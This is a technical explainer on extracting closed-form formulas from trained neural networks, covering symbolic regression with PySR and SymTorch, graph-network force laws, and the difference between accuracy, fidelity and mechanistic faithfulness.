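# Extracting Closed-Form Formulas from Trained Neural Networks: Manual and Automated Methods and Their Reliability

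## What it means to extract a formula from a network

Extracting a formula from a neural network means finding a short mathematical expression that can replace the network or some part of it. A neural network is a function, fitted to examples by a computer, that takes in numbers, such as the masses and positions of two planets, and outputs numbers, such as the force between them. Fitting sets the network's constants, which range from a handful in a classroom example to billions in a large language model, and a person learns almost nothing by reading them. A formula such as Gm₁m₂/r² fits on one line, and a physicist can check it, differentiate it and argue about it.

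### A network is already a formula

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a constant called a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. If every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before, the network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the right answers in the training examples.

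A small network fits on one line. Münchmeyer and Shiu (2024), in *Lecture 8*, of a university course on machine learning in physics, reproduce one from Simon Prince's textbook. It has one input x, three hidden neurons and one output y:

y = φ₀ + φ₁·ReLU(θ₁₀ + θ₁₁x) + φ₂·ReLU(θ₂₀ + θ₂₁x) + φ₃·ReLU(θ₃₀ + θ₃₁x)

The equation and its ten constants describe the network exactly. Each hidden neuron contributes a straight line that ReLU clips at zero, so the graph of y is a chain of at most four straight pieces. The only problem is that the equation gets longer as the network grows. A thousand hidden neurons produce a thousand terms, and adding a second hidden layer puts a sum of that length inside each term of another sum.

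Two hidden neurons are enough to show what a shorter formula would buy. Suppose that training ends with

y = 0.5·ReLU(2x) + 0.25·ReLU(−4x).

When x is positive, the second term is zero and the first equals x. When x is negative, the first term is zero and the second equals −x. The network therefore computes |x|, and working this out from its four weights is a way of extracting a formula by hand. In larger networks, equally simple functions can be much harder to find in the weights. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and about a million weights and biases in total, to tell whether a point lies inside or outside the ellipse x₁² + 2x₂² = 1.

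### What counts as a closed form

The goal is usually called a closed-form formula, a term mathematicians have never quite agreed how to define. In *Closed Forms*, Borwein and Crandall (2010) review seven approaches to a definition and treat none as final. Everyone accepts an expression with finitely many symbols, built from arithmetic and a few familiar functions such as roots, exponentials, logarithms and sines. Mathematicians disagree about infinite sums and more exotic functions, partly because they can always name an awkward object and then count it as a building block. The Lambert W function, which solves y·eʸ = x for y, became a building block this way and is now standard in computer algebra systems.

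In practice, people avoid the dispute by listing the permitted operations in advance, in what is called the operator library. A closed-form formula is then a finite expression built from variables, constants and the operations in the library, such as +, ×, sin and exp. The formula must also be short enough to read, because otherwise the million-constant network would itself qualify whenever the library contained ReLU.

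Length is easy to count. PySR, a widely used search program, by default counts every operation, variable and constant, so 3.2 + x₁ has size 3. Readability is harder to measure because it depends on the reader. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, gives the example of the dilogarithm, a special function that looks ordinary to a particle physicist and very odd to someone who studies fluids. Wetzel adds that even a tiny formula needs context, since de Broglie's equation, λ = h/p, means little to a reader who does not know that it assigns a wavelength to matter.

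### Searching, distilling and working by hand

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed shape, such as a straight line, and fits the constants. Symbolic regression searches over the shapes too, as *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025), a physics paper, explains in its appendix. The search is automated and looks for formulas that are both short and close to a given set of input-output pairs. Since a longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, the search returns a list, called the Pareto front, of formulas that no other found formula beats on both simplicity and accuracy. A person or a scoring rule then has to choose a formula from the list.

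Symbolic distillation runs the same search on the inputs and outputs of a trained network, or of one of its components, instead of on the original measurements. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents a software package that does this for any chosen component. The package records the component's inputs and outputs while sample data passes through the network, gives them to PySR, and can then replace the component with the chosen formula.

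Training a network first can make an otherwise infeasible search for a formula practical. Suppose the true law applies a function g to each of a hundred objects, adds up the results and applies a function f to the sum, and that there are a billion candidate formulas for each function. A search on the raw data must consider all 10¹⁸ pairs of candidates. If the network has separate parts for f and g, the two formulas can be found in separate searches of a billion candidates each.

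In manual extraction, a person rather than an automated search proposes the form of the formula after looking at weights, activations or plots, then fits its constants and checks it. Scientists did this with measurements long before neural networks existed. Cranmer counts Kepler's third law, which Kepler found in thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations, as symbolic regression done by hand. Unlike Kepler, someone studying a network can inspect every intermediate number in the computation.

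Automated search for formulas goes back to the 1970s and 1980s, when programs such as BACON used rules of thumb to find simple physical laws in idealised data. Genetic programming made the search more flexible by keeping a population of formulas, favouring those that fit the data, and altering and recombining them over many generations. Eureqa, which Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University released in 2009, brought the method to scientists with real, noisy data. Other researchers had been extracting if-then rules from trained networks since the late 1980s. Researchers began extracting equations from networks around 2020. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained networks on simulated particles, ran Eureqa on the networks' internal parts and recovered many of the force laws used in the simulations.

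### Why people want formulas

The oldest motive for extracting a formula is to find laws. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), researchers trained a network on the observed paths of the Sun, planets and moons, distilled the part that played the role of a force into a formula, and got Newton's law of gravitation. This was a good test of the method because the law was already known. Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without a known answer, predicting how much denser than average the universe is around a given clump of dark matter. Their distilled formula had an average error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula based on scientists' own reasoning.

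Others extract formulas to look for a network's mistakes. Tan and colleagues had a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, multiply three-digit numbers, and fitted formulas to its answers. Their scoring rule selected x₀x₁ plus an extra term, x₁/(1.66 − 31.3·sin x₀). They read the extra term as a sign of systematic error, though the plain product was also on the Pareto front. The extra term does not establish that the model computes a sine, because a search that has sin in its library will use it to fit scattered mistakes if that lowers the error.

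Formulas can also help with prediction outside the range of the training data. Beyond its last joint a ReLU network continues in a straight line, whatever the true function does there, whereas a formula of the right shape keeps its shape. (A formula of the wrong shape can go wrong just as badly.)

Finally, a short formula can take less compute to run. Tan and colleagues replaced between one and seven MLP layers of another language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with formulas. The model produced text 2–19% faster, but its predictions got worse. Skipping the layers altogether gave about the same speedup but hurt the predictions more.

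### Accuracy, output fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness

These motives require different properties of a formula, and the statement "we extracted this formula from the network" may not make clear which ones it has. Accuracy is how close the formula is to the true data or law. Output fidelity is how close the formula's outputs are to the network's outputs on stated inputs. Mechanistic faithfulness is how well the formula's intermediate steps correspond to the network's internal computations. A formula can have any of these properties without the others, except that a formula that reproduces every step of the network also reproduces its outputs.

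Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, saw the conflict between accuracy and fidelity in the older work on if-then rules. Write h for the true function, N for the network and F for whatever someone extracted from it. For a task with yes-or-no answers,

accuracy = 1 − Prob[F(x) ≠ h(x)]
fidelity = 1 − Prob[F(x) ≠ N(x)]

When the network gets an input wrong, F loses accuracy if it copies the mistake and loses fidelity if it corrects it. An F with perfect fidelity is therefore only as accurate as the network. Zhou advised deciding on the goal first. Someone who wants a good, readable predictor should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy. For the second goal, an F that is more accurate than the network is a bad result, because it cannot be a description of how the network behaves.

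Cranmer and colleagues repeated the dark matter work with the densest 20% of the clumps held back. The search found a formula of the same form as before, and they fitted its constants to the remaining data. The formula predicted the held-back clumps more accurately than the network did.

| | Average error on training data | Average error on the held-back clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
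| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network did better on familiar data, and the formula did much better on the held-back clumps. A cosmologist would welcome that result, but it means the formula cannot have high output fidelity on those clumps. The network's average error there is 0.142 and the formula's is 0.0892, so their predictions must differ by at least 0.0528 on average.

Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. The network predicted best on the one trajectory it had trained on, but the formulas distilled from it had a much lower error across 200 other trajectories.

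A formula can also fit the data well when the network uses a different one. Wetzel built a data set with four variables in which x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ are either both above 1 or both below 1, so either product alone is enough to classify the points. A symbolic search on the data returned x₁x₂, but Wetzel's analysis of the network showed that it used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Both formulas classify the points in this data set well. They could disagree about a point with x₁x₂ slightly above 1 and x₃x₄ far below it, but the data set contains no such point. The definition of output fidelity therefore has to refer to stated inputs.

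A network can predict well without containing the law behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) on planetary orbits and then tuned it to predict forces. Symbolic regression on five different samples of its force predictions gave five different equations, none of them Newton's. The networks that have yielded force laws were built so that one part had to represent the interaction between pairs of bodies.

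Mechanistic faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish, because a formula can match a network's outputs perfectly and still get there by other steps. Multiplication shows this well. For all numbers x and y,

xy = ((x+y)² − (x−y)²)/4.

The two sides of xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 compute the same product by different steps. With x = 3 and y = 5, the left side multiplies once to get 15. The right side adds and subtracts the inputs to get 8 and −2, squares these to get 64 and 4, subtracts to get 60, and divides by four to get 15. Because the two sides agree on every input, no test of outputs can distinguish them.

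A network may compute a product in this longer way because most networks have no part that multiplies two inputs. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this identity to build approximate multiplication out of ReLU neurons. *SINDy-KANs* (2026) gives it as the way to form products in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), a design in which each connection carries a learned function of one variable and the nodes only add. *KAN* (2024) reports that such a network, when trained to multiply, used the similar identity 2xy = (x+y)² − (x² + y²).

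The difference matters when someone changes the network's intermediate steps. If a network uses the first identity, setting (x−y)² to zero changes its answer for 3 and 5 from 15 to 16. Nobody could predict this from the formula xy alone, because it has no such step. Anyone who wants to repair or edit a network needs to know which steps it uses.

It matters for unfamiliar inputs too. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, showed that four ordinary neurons with a smooth activation function σ can multiply two numbers u and v, using only their sum and difference:

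m(u,v) = [σ(u+v) + σ(−u−v) − σ(u−v) − σ(−u+v)] / (4σ₂),

where σ₂ is the second derivative of σ at zero. Near zero σ is roughly a constant plus a linear term plus σ₂z²/2. The constants and the linear terms cancel, and the squares leave uv, by the same identity as before. The match is close only for small inputs. If σ is the exponential function, for instance, m(u,v) works out to exactly sinh(u)·sinh(v). At u = v = 0.1 this gives 0.01003 where the true product is 0.01, and at u = v = 2 it gives 13.2 where the true product is 4. A tester who tried only small inputs would report that the network computes uv, with an error of a fraction of a percent.

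## Choosing the component and preparing the network

The first step in extracting a formula is to choose which part of the network it should replace and which variables it may contain. These choices largely determine whether the extraction succeeds, because a search can find a short formula only if one exists for what that part computes. The clearest successes come from networks that researchers designed and trained with the formula in mind.

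### Dividing the search

If a law has the form y = f(g(x)), the data contain x and y but no values of g(x), so checking a candidate for g requires pairing it with a candidate for f. With N candidates for each function, there are N² pairs to check, as in the earlier example of 10¹⁸ pairs. A trained network with a separate part for g supplies the missing values, so each function can be searched for separately, which leaves only 2N candidates. The reduction grows with the depth of the nesting. For three nested functions and N = 1,000, there are 3,000 candidates to check instead of a billion combinations.

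These counts measure the size of the problem, not the running time, because search programs do not try candidates one by one. To test the search without the split, Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa directly on simulations of six particles under an inverse-square force, with the features of every particle as inputs. One formula it found for the acceleration of particle 2 fitted badly. It used coordinates of particles 1, 4 and 6 but omitted masses, distances and the position of particle 2 itself.

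The saving is available only if the network divides the computation in the same way as the law. Tan and colleagues warn that training can instead spread one function over several parts of a network. Searching any one of those parts for a short formula will then fail, because none exists.

### A network with a place for forces

The standard example is a graph network, which takes in a set of objects and the connections between them. Cranmer and colleagues used one in 2020 to recover force laws from simulated particles, and Tan and colleagues repeated the work in 2026 with new variations. In the newer version, four particles move in a plane, and each has two position coordinates, two velocity components, a charge and a mass. The network has to predict every particle's acceleration from these six numbers per particle.

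It does so in three steps:

1. The edge model, an MLP, takes the twelve numbers that describe a receiving particle i and a sending particle j, and outputs a list of numbers called a message.
2. The network adds up all the messages to particle i.
3. The node model, a second MLP, takes this sum and the six numbers for particle i, and outputs the acceleration of i.

In symbols, with vᵢ for the six numbers, φᵉ for the edge model and φᵛ for the node model,

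aᵢ = φᵛ(vᵢ, Σⱼ φᵉ(vᵢ, vⱼ)).

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure as the graph network. A physicist calculates the force between each pair of particles, adds up the forces on each particle, and divides the sum by the particle's mass to get its acceleration. The edge model is therefore the obvious component to replace with a formula. But the network is trained only on accelerations, so it isn't clear why its messages would represent forces.

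### Why the messages are mixtures of the forces

Cranmer and colleagues give a short argument, which leaves mass aside. Take one receiving particle, and write φ(e) for the node model's output when the summed message is e. Assume that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. If a single particle exerts a force f₁ and sends the message e₁, then φ(e₁) = f₁. If two particles act at once, their forces add, so φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂. Together these give

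φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂).

A continuous function with this property is linear, which means that φ multiplies the message by some matrix A, and f = Ae. Forces in a plane have two components and can point in any direction, so the outputs of A must cover the whole plane. If the message also consists of two numbers, A is a 2×2 matrix that covers the plane, and such a matrix has an inverse. Hence

e = A⁻¹f,

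and each number in the message is a fixed mixture of the two force components.

The mixing does little harm, because the force law is still visible in the mixture. Write Δx and Δy for the differences between the two particles' coordinates and r for their distance. Under inverse-square attraction the force on particle 1 has the components −m₁m₂Δx/r³ and −m₁m₂Δy/r³. (The third power of r appears because Δx/r and Δy/r give the direction.) Any mixture of the two has the form m₁m₂(aΔx + bΔy)/r³. For particles joined by springs, where the force is −(r − 1) along the line between them, Tan and colleagues extracted this formula for one number in the message:

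(1/r − 0.9995)(0.886Δy + 1.856Δx) + 0.032.

The first bracket is the spring law, since −(r − 1)/r = 1/r − 1, and the second is the mixture.

If the message consists of 100 numbers, the argument fails at its last step. The matrix A then has two rows and 100 columns, and it maps 98 dimensions of the message space to zero. The message can contain anything in those dimensions, so a single number in it need not resemble a force.

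Training also doesn't enforce the assumption about any number of particles, because it always uses the same number. With four particles, each one receives three messages. If every message contains an extra constant c, the node model can subtract 3c, so a stray constant such as the 0.032 above doesn't increase the network's error. With wide messages, the edge model could even copy each sender's properties into the message and leave the force calculation to the node model, as Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, an early version of the work. They trained networks on four or six bodies and then tested them on more. The errors of networks with wide messages rose sharply, while networks with two or three numbers per message did better.

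### Five ways to train the messages

Tan and colleagues compared five ways of training the network, which differ in how they limit the messages.

- The standard network has 100 numbers per message and no restriction.
- The bottleneck network has two, the dimension of the simulated world.
- The L1 network has 100, but training adds a penalty proportional to their average absolute size, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero.
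- In the KL network (named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), the edge model outputs a mean and a variance for each of 100 numbers, and the network draws the message at random from them. A penalty pulls each distribution towards mean 0 and variance 1, which is pure noise, so a number can carry information only at a cost.
- The pruning network starts with 100 and loses them during training. At each stage the program sets to zero the numbers that vary least over a sample of 10,240 inputs.

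They trained each type of network on four force laws: springs, electric charges, and attraction proportional to 1/r and to 1/r². They then searched for a formula for each of two numbers in the message, choosing the two most important if there were more. This took eight searches per type of network. The third column of the table counts a force law only if its two formulas together cover both directions in the plane, which is stricter than their own count.

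| Network | Correct formulas (of 8) | Laws recovered in both directions (of 4) | Prediction error, springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Bottleneck | 8 | 4 | 0.16 |
| L1 | 6 | 2 | 0.20 |
| KL | 4 | 2 | 7.29 |
| Pruning | 8 | 4 | 0.23 |

A formula counts as correct here if it has the right form, whatever its constants. The footnotes to the results describe omissions and additions in formulas that met this standard. Both of the standard network's spring formulas contain only Δy, so they omit the horizontal direction. In three of the L1 network's six successes, at least one message lacks Δx or Δy. One of the pruning network's formulas has a small constant added inside a term, and another lacks Δy. The notes on the KL network's four successes and the bottleneck network's two charge formulas don't indicate a problem, because in those cases one message contains Δx and the other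 contains Δy.

Nobody could have picked the right network from the prediction errors in the last column. The standard network's error on springs is close to the pruning network's, and its error on charges is slightly lower than the bottleneck network's (18.2 against 19.1). The KL network's error on springs was about thirty times as large as the others', but it still yielded the spring law.

The ranking was similar in the 2020 experiments. Cranmer and colleagues searched for a formula for one number per message in eight simulations. They recovered the law in all eight with the bottleneck network, six with L1, four with KL and none with the standard network. These results depend on the search as well as the network. With PySR, the KL network on three-dimensional springs was counted as a success, but the same case is listed as a failure with Eureqa, which found the formula 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz.

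A bottleneck requires the researcher to know the right dimension in advance. Pruning, which Tan and colleagues present as a way around this, has the same requirement as they describe it, because it continues until the message matches the dimension of the system. For an unknown dimension, the 2019 paper suggested shrinking the message until predictions get worse. The L1 penalty can reveal the dimension without a target. When Cranmer and colleagues applied it to dark matter, one number in the message varied by about 10⁻² and each of the other 99 by less than 10⁻⁸, so they needed a formula for only one.

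### Variables chosen by hand

In SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, a worked example with code, people did part of the automated search's work by choosing its variables in advance. The edge model takes twelve numbers, but the search receives seven variables: Δx, Δy, r, the two charges and the two masses. Whoever chose them knew that only relative positions matter, that distance matters and that velocity does not. The code also adds 0.01 to r because the simulator does so to prevent division by zero.

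Besides saving time, these choices affected which laws the search could express exactly. Tan and colleagues' library contained +, −, ×, 1/x, exp and log, with exp and log allowed to act only on a single variable or constant. These operations can't produce a square root, which is needed to calculate the distance r = √(Δx² + Δy²). Three of the four laws (charges, springs and 1/r²) contain an odd power of r, so without r as an input, the search could not have expressed them exactly with a formula of any length.

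Supplying good variables is sensible, and physicists often do it, but it limits what the experiments demonstrate. They show that a search can find how a force depends on distance, mass and charge once someone has chosen those variables. For an unfamiliar network, identifying the relevant variables may take most of the effort.

### The missing mass

The force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂, but the formulas that Tan and colleagues recovered for attraction contain only m₂, the mass of the sending particle. The 2019 paper had already left out m₁, describing m₂/r as the true force for its 1/r law.

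The search made no mistake here. The network predicts accelerations, and the acceleration of particle 1 is

a₁ = (1/m₁) Σⱼ m₁mⱼ/rⱼ²,

leaving out directions. Since m₁ is the same in every term of the sum, it cancels. Suppose particle 1 has mass 2, and two particles of masses 3 and 5 pull it in the same direction from distance 1. If the edge model computes forces, the messages are 6 and 10, and the node model divides their sum by 2 to get 8. If the edge model computes accelerations, the messages are 3 and 5, and the node model passes on their sum, which is also 8. The two networks agree on every input, so no amount of data on accelerations can favour one over the other. More generally, the edge model can multiply its messages by any nonzero function of the receiving particle's own properties, as long as the node model divides by it again. The derivation above permits this, because it finds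 a matrix A for one receiving particle at a time.

For charges and springs, the published formulas also lack m₁, but here the absence means that the edge model computed forces rather than accelerations. A spring's force does not depend on mass, so an edge model that computed accelerations would have to divide by m₁. The node model did that division instead. In each published example, training divided the computation so that m₁ stayed out of the edge model, although nobody had specified this.

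So m₂/r² correctly describes the component, but it is not the force. Treating it as the force would also break Newton's third law, because the pull on body 1 would be m₂/r² and the pull on body 2 would be m₁/r².

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* removes the ambiguity by building more physics into the network. Each of 31 bodies in the solar system has one adjustable number, and the network divides the body's summed messages by it, as Newton's second law divides force by mass. The network also computes a single message for each pair of bodies and applies it to one body and its negative to the other, as the third law requires. The messages can therefore no longer be accelerations, which are equal and opposite only when the masses are equal. Doubling every message and every adjustable number would still leave the predicted accelerations unchanged, so the researchers fixed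 the Sun's number at 1. The other numbers then served as estimates of the bodies' masses relative to the Sun's. This method assumes Newton's second and third laws, so only the law of gravitation is left to discover.

Another option is to extract energy. Cranmer and colleagues built a network that adds up one energy for each particle and one for each pair, then computes the motion from the derivatives of the total. A pair's energy is a single number, so the message needs no bottleneck or penalty. For charged particles, they recovered 0.0019q₁q₂/r plus terms that depend only on the charges. These terms stay constant as the particles move, so they do not affect the motion and are another part of the formula that training leaves undetermined.

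### Components in other kinds of network

The same problem appears wherever a component passes its results to another trained part. In Tan and colleagues' work on the Lorenz system, the network saw ten measurements that were random mixtures of the three true variables. A linear layer reduced the ten to three, an MLP computed their rates of change, and a second linear layer converted these back. Linear layers cannot compute the Lorenz system's products, so the MLP had to do it, and this made it the right component. But the network was free to use any three mixtures of the true variables. The first Lorenz equation is simply 10(z_y − z_x), while the first formula distilled from the MLP was

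(−0.14x₂ + 11.59)(x₂ − x₀) + (0.82x₁ + 4.16)(0.50x₂ + 0.61x₀ + x₁ + 7.09) − 34.48.

Some of the difference comes from the MLP's errors. But unlike the force laws, the Lorenz equations would be hard to recognise in mixed variables even if the MLP were perfect, because mixing turns one product into a sum of many products.

*Automated discovery of symbolic laws governing skill acquisition from naturally occurring data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to psychology, using records from Lumosity's brain-training games. The network has one part that weights each past practice session, a second that estimates the player's mastery of a skill, and a third that converts mastery into a predicted score with a standard formula from the theory of testing. Nobody can observe mastery directly, so the values the search needs exist only inside the network.

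They prepared the network with a penalty that pushed all the session weights towards 1. The weights moved there with almost no loss of fit, so a plain count of sessions could replace the weighting part. They then ranked the variables by how strongly the mastery estimate responded to each, and gave only the important ones to the search. On simulated learners with low noise, this recovered the laws built into the simulation. At higher noise, it could no longer reliably tell a power law from an exponential one. For real players' attention skill, it gave 0.544 − n^(−0.081), where n counts practice sessions, which fitted the estimates about as well as a classical power law (R² of 0.856 against 0.850, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). The constants mean little outside this network, for the same reason that m₁ went missing: doubling every mastery and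 every difficulty in the scoring formula, and halving the factor that multiplies their difference, leaves every predicted score unchanged.

Researchers have no such guide to what a part of a language model should compute. When Tan and colleagues replaced MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with formulas, they first replaced each of the 28 layers in turn and ranked them by how much the replacement hurt the model's predictions. The layers had too many inputs and outputs for a formula search, so they kept only the 32 combinations of inputs and 8 combinations of outputs that varied most. As a control, they applied the same compression but kept the original layer. In most cases, this hurt predictions about as much as the formulas did. Most of the damage therefore came from the compression, and better formulas would not have repaired it.

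### Training the network to be smoother

Sometimes the component is the whole network, and preparing it means shaping the function it computes. If researchers know a differential equation that this function should satisfy, they can penalise violations of it during training. Tan and colleagues did this with ten measurements of temperature along a rod. Their network predicted much better than one trained without the penalty, and a search for a formula to fit its outputs returned the exact solution, an exponential in time multiplied by a sine in position.

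Most data sets come with no such equation. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Dhar, Fong and Motani (2025) tried a general remedy, making the network smoother. They added a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the average squared size of the output's derivatives with respect to the inputs, so that small changes in the input have small effects. They tested it on five public data sets with 8 to 11 inputs, using a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. For each data set, they tried five penalty strengths and reported the best formula. The table gives R² values.

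| Data set | Network | Formula, ordinary training | Formula, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| California housing | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Concrete strength | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Diabetes | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Red wine quality | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Dhar and colleagues report that the formula's R² improved by 120% on average. Most of that comes from the concrete dataset, where it improved by 515%. The average improvement on the other four datasets is about 21%. They also call this a gain in fidelity, but the scores appear to measure accuracy on the data rather than agreement with the network. They are listed alongside scores for rival methods that never used the network, and several are identical to four decimal places for differently trained networks, which would be unlikely if each formula were compared with its own network.

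The concrete result does not look like an effect of smoothness either. The formula scored 0.60 at λ = 0.001, 0.10 at 0.01, 0.42 at 0.05, and 0.10 at both 0.1 and 0.5. If smoothness were helping, the scores should follow some trend, but they vary irregularly, as they would if the search found a good formula only some of the time. Another test suggests the same explanation, since adding random noise to the training labels with no penalty raised the formula's score from 0.10 to 0.36. If the scores vary this way, picking the best of five attempts would produce an improvement even if the penalty did nothing.

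Dhar and colleagues report that the smoothed networks predicted almost as well as the ordinary ones but took about ten times as long to train. Predictions can only stay that accurate under weak penalties, because a strong enough penalty flattens the network's output to a constant. The researchers also extracted a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no questions, from the concrete network. The tree scored 0.71 with or without smoothing, compared with 0.60 for the best formula. The ordinary network was therefore not too rough to imitate, and the low score of 0.10 must be due in good part to the search, which had only four arithmetic operations and 30 generations to work with.

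## Searching for the formula automatically

The results on concrete strength show that a formula search can fail because of its settings, regardless of the network. The user chooses the data, the allowed operations, how long the search runs and how to pick one formula from the results. SymTorch uses PySR for the search, and together both programs provide examples of how each choice affects the outcome.

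### Setting up the search

The first step is to record the component's inputs and outputs. If the component outputs several numbers, SymTorch runs a separate search for each one. A few thousand examples are usually enough. Tan and colleagues used 5,000 for each force law.

The search can use inputs that were never measured, because a trained network produces an output for any input. Besides the temperature of a rod, Tan and colleagues studied a wave and a damped oscillator, again with ten measurements each and a penalty for breaking the relevant equation. For all three, they searched for a formula using the trained network's outputs at 5,000 new points instead of the original ten measurements. The extra points help only where the network's outputs are accurate, and the physics penalty gave some reason to trust them here.

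The second step is to choose the operator library and set how much each operation adds to a formula's size. SymTorch's default library contains +, ×, 1/x, sin and exp. Most operations add 1, but sin and exp add 3, so a formula with a sine has to fit noticeably better to justify its extra size. The user can also limit the total size (25 for the force laws) and forbid combinations such as sin(sin x).

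A search can only approximate a function that it cannot build from its library. *MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the Colebrook equation for friction in pipes, whose exact solution needs the Lambert W function. A genetic search without W in its library returned approximations made of logarithms. A user cannot tell from such a result that the library was too small.

### How PySR evolves formulas

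PySR stores each formula as a tree. The tree for 2x + 1 has + at the top, with the constant 1 on one branch and × on the other, and × has branches to 2 and x. It has five nodes, so the formula has size 5. The program starts with several separate populations of formulas and repeats the following steps:

1. It draws a few formulas at random from one population, usually two, and compares their fitness, which combines accuracy and size. The fittest wins with a fixed probability. If it doesn't win, the next fittest gets the same chance, and so on.
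2. It copies the winner and changes the copy by altering, adding or removing a node. Alternatively, it swaps a branch of the copy with a branch of the next-fittest formula.
3. It accepts or rejects the new formula at random, with a probability that depends on its fitness.
4. After a set number of these contests, it simplifies formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x, for example) and fits their constants.
5. After several rounds, some formulas migrate to other populations.

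Throughout the search, PySR keeps the best formula it has found at each size, and these make up the Pareto front.

Fitting the constants separately is important because a formula with the right shape but the wrong constants can fit the data poorly. Suppose the true law is 2x² + 1 and a mutation produces 5x² + 9. At x = 1 the mutated formula gives 14 instead of 3, so it would probably score worse than a formula of the wrong shape that happened to pass near the data. A numerical optimiser can then make the formula exact by adjusting 5 and 9 to 2 and 1.

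Because the process is random, two runs can return different fronts, and no run can rule out a better formula. Repeating a search takes little time, at least for small components. Each search on the edge model took about ten minutes on a computer with an Apple M4 Max chip.

### Choosing one formula

PySR can choose from the front automatically. Write loss for a formula's average error on the data, and number the formulas on the front from shortest to longest. The score of formula j is

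score_j = −log(loss_j / loss_(j−1)) / (complexity_j − complexity_(j−1)),

where complexity is the size described above and log is the natural logarithm. The score measures the proportional drop in error per added node, and the highest score wins.

For the 1/r² force law, Tan and colleagues publish a complete front for one number in the pruning network's message. The table shows the last five formulas on that front and omits their constant factors and an added constant of 0.08. The scores are calculated from the published losses.

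| Size | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The longer formulas add the parts of the law one at a time: the mass, then the second direction, then the right mixture of the two. Going from size 16 to size 18 halves the loss, which gives a score of −log(0.0128/0.0260)/2 = 0.35. The next two nodes reduce the loss by only 2%, for a score of 0.01. The formula of size 18 has the highest score, and its form is correct.

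It wins by a small margin, though. If the loss at size 16 had been 2% lower, the rule would have selected the formula with equal weights on Δx and Δy, even though its error is twice as large. PySR's default setting guards against this by excluding every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the front. The limit here is 0.0188, so only the last two formulas qualify.

Choosing a formula that is too short can also distort its constants. The damped oscillator follows e^(−2t)·cos(19.90t − 0.10), apart from a constant factor close to 1. Tan and colleagues reported the formula of size 13 for all three physical systems, and for the oscillator it was e^(−2.000t)·cos(19.625t). Including the shift of 0.10 would have taken two more nodes. The search compensated for the missing shift with a lower frequency, which is 1.4% below the true value.

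### A language model's arithmetic

The selection rule worked less well on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the small language model whose multiplication formula contained an unexpected sine. Tan and colleagues also had the model add two three-digit numbers, count the 1s in a six-digit string of 1s and 0s, and convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. For each input, they wrote a prompt, had the model generate its most likely answer, and used a text-matching rule to extract the final number. The component is therefore this whole procedure, so if the text-matching rule extracted the wrong number, the search would count that as the model's mistake.

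For addition, the correct formula x₀ + x₁ was on the Pareto front, but the rule selected

x₀ + x₁·[1.07 + 1/(x₀ − 70.16) − ε·(x₁ + 1/(sin x₁ + 0.80))],

where ε is a small constant. Tan and colleagues read these extra terms, like the sine, as systematic errors. The alternative is that the search overfitted, meaning that it used them to match a few scattered mistakes that follow no rule.

The multiplication formula looks like overfitting. It multiplies x₁ by x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin x₀), where the correct factor is x₀. With the published constants, the extra fraction changes the product by about 1% at most, except when 31.3·sin x₀ is very close to 1.66. Among the 900 three-digit numbers, this happens only at 132, 223, 842 and 933, where the fraction is between about 300 and 1,700 in absolute value, often larger than x₀. Its exact size depends on digits lost in rounding. Such a formula can lower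 the average error if the model gave a few wildly wrong answers for one of those numbers, but it would be a strange description of how a language model multiplies.

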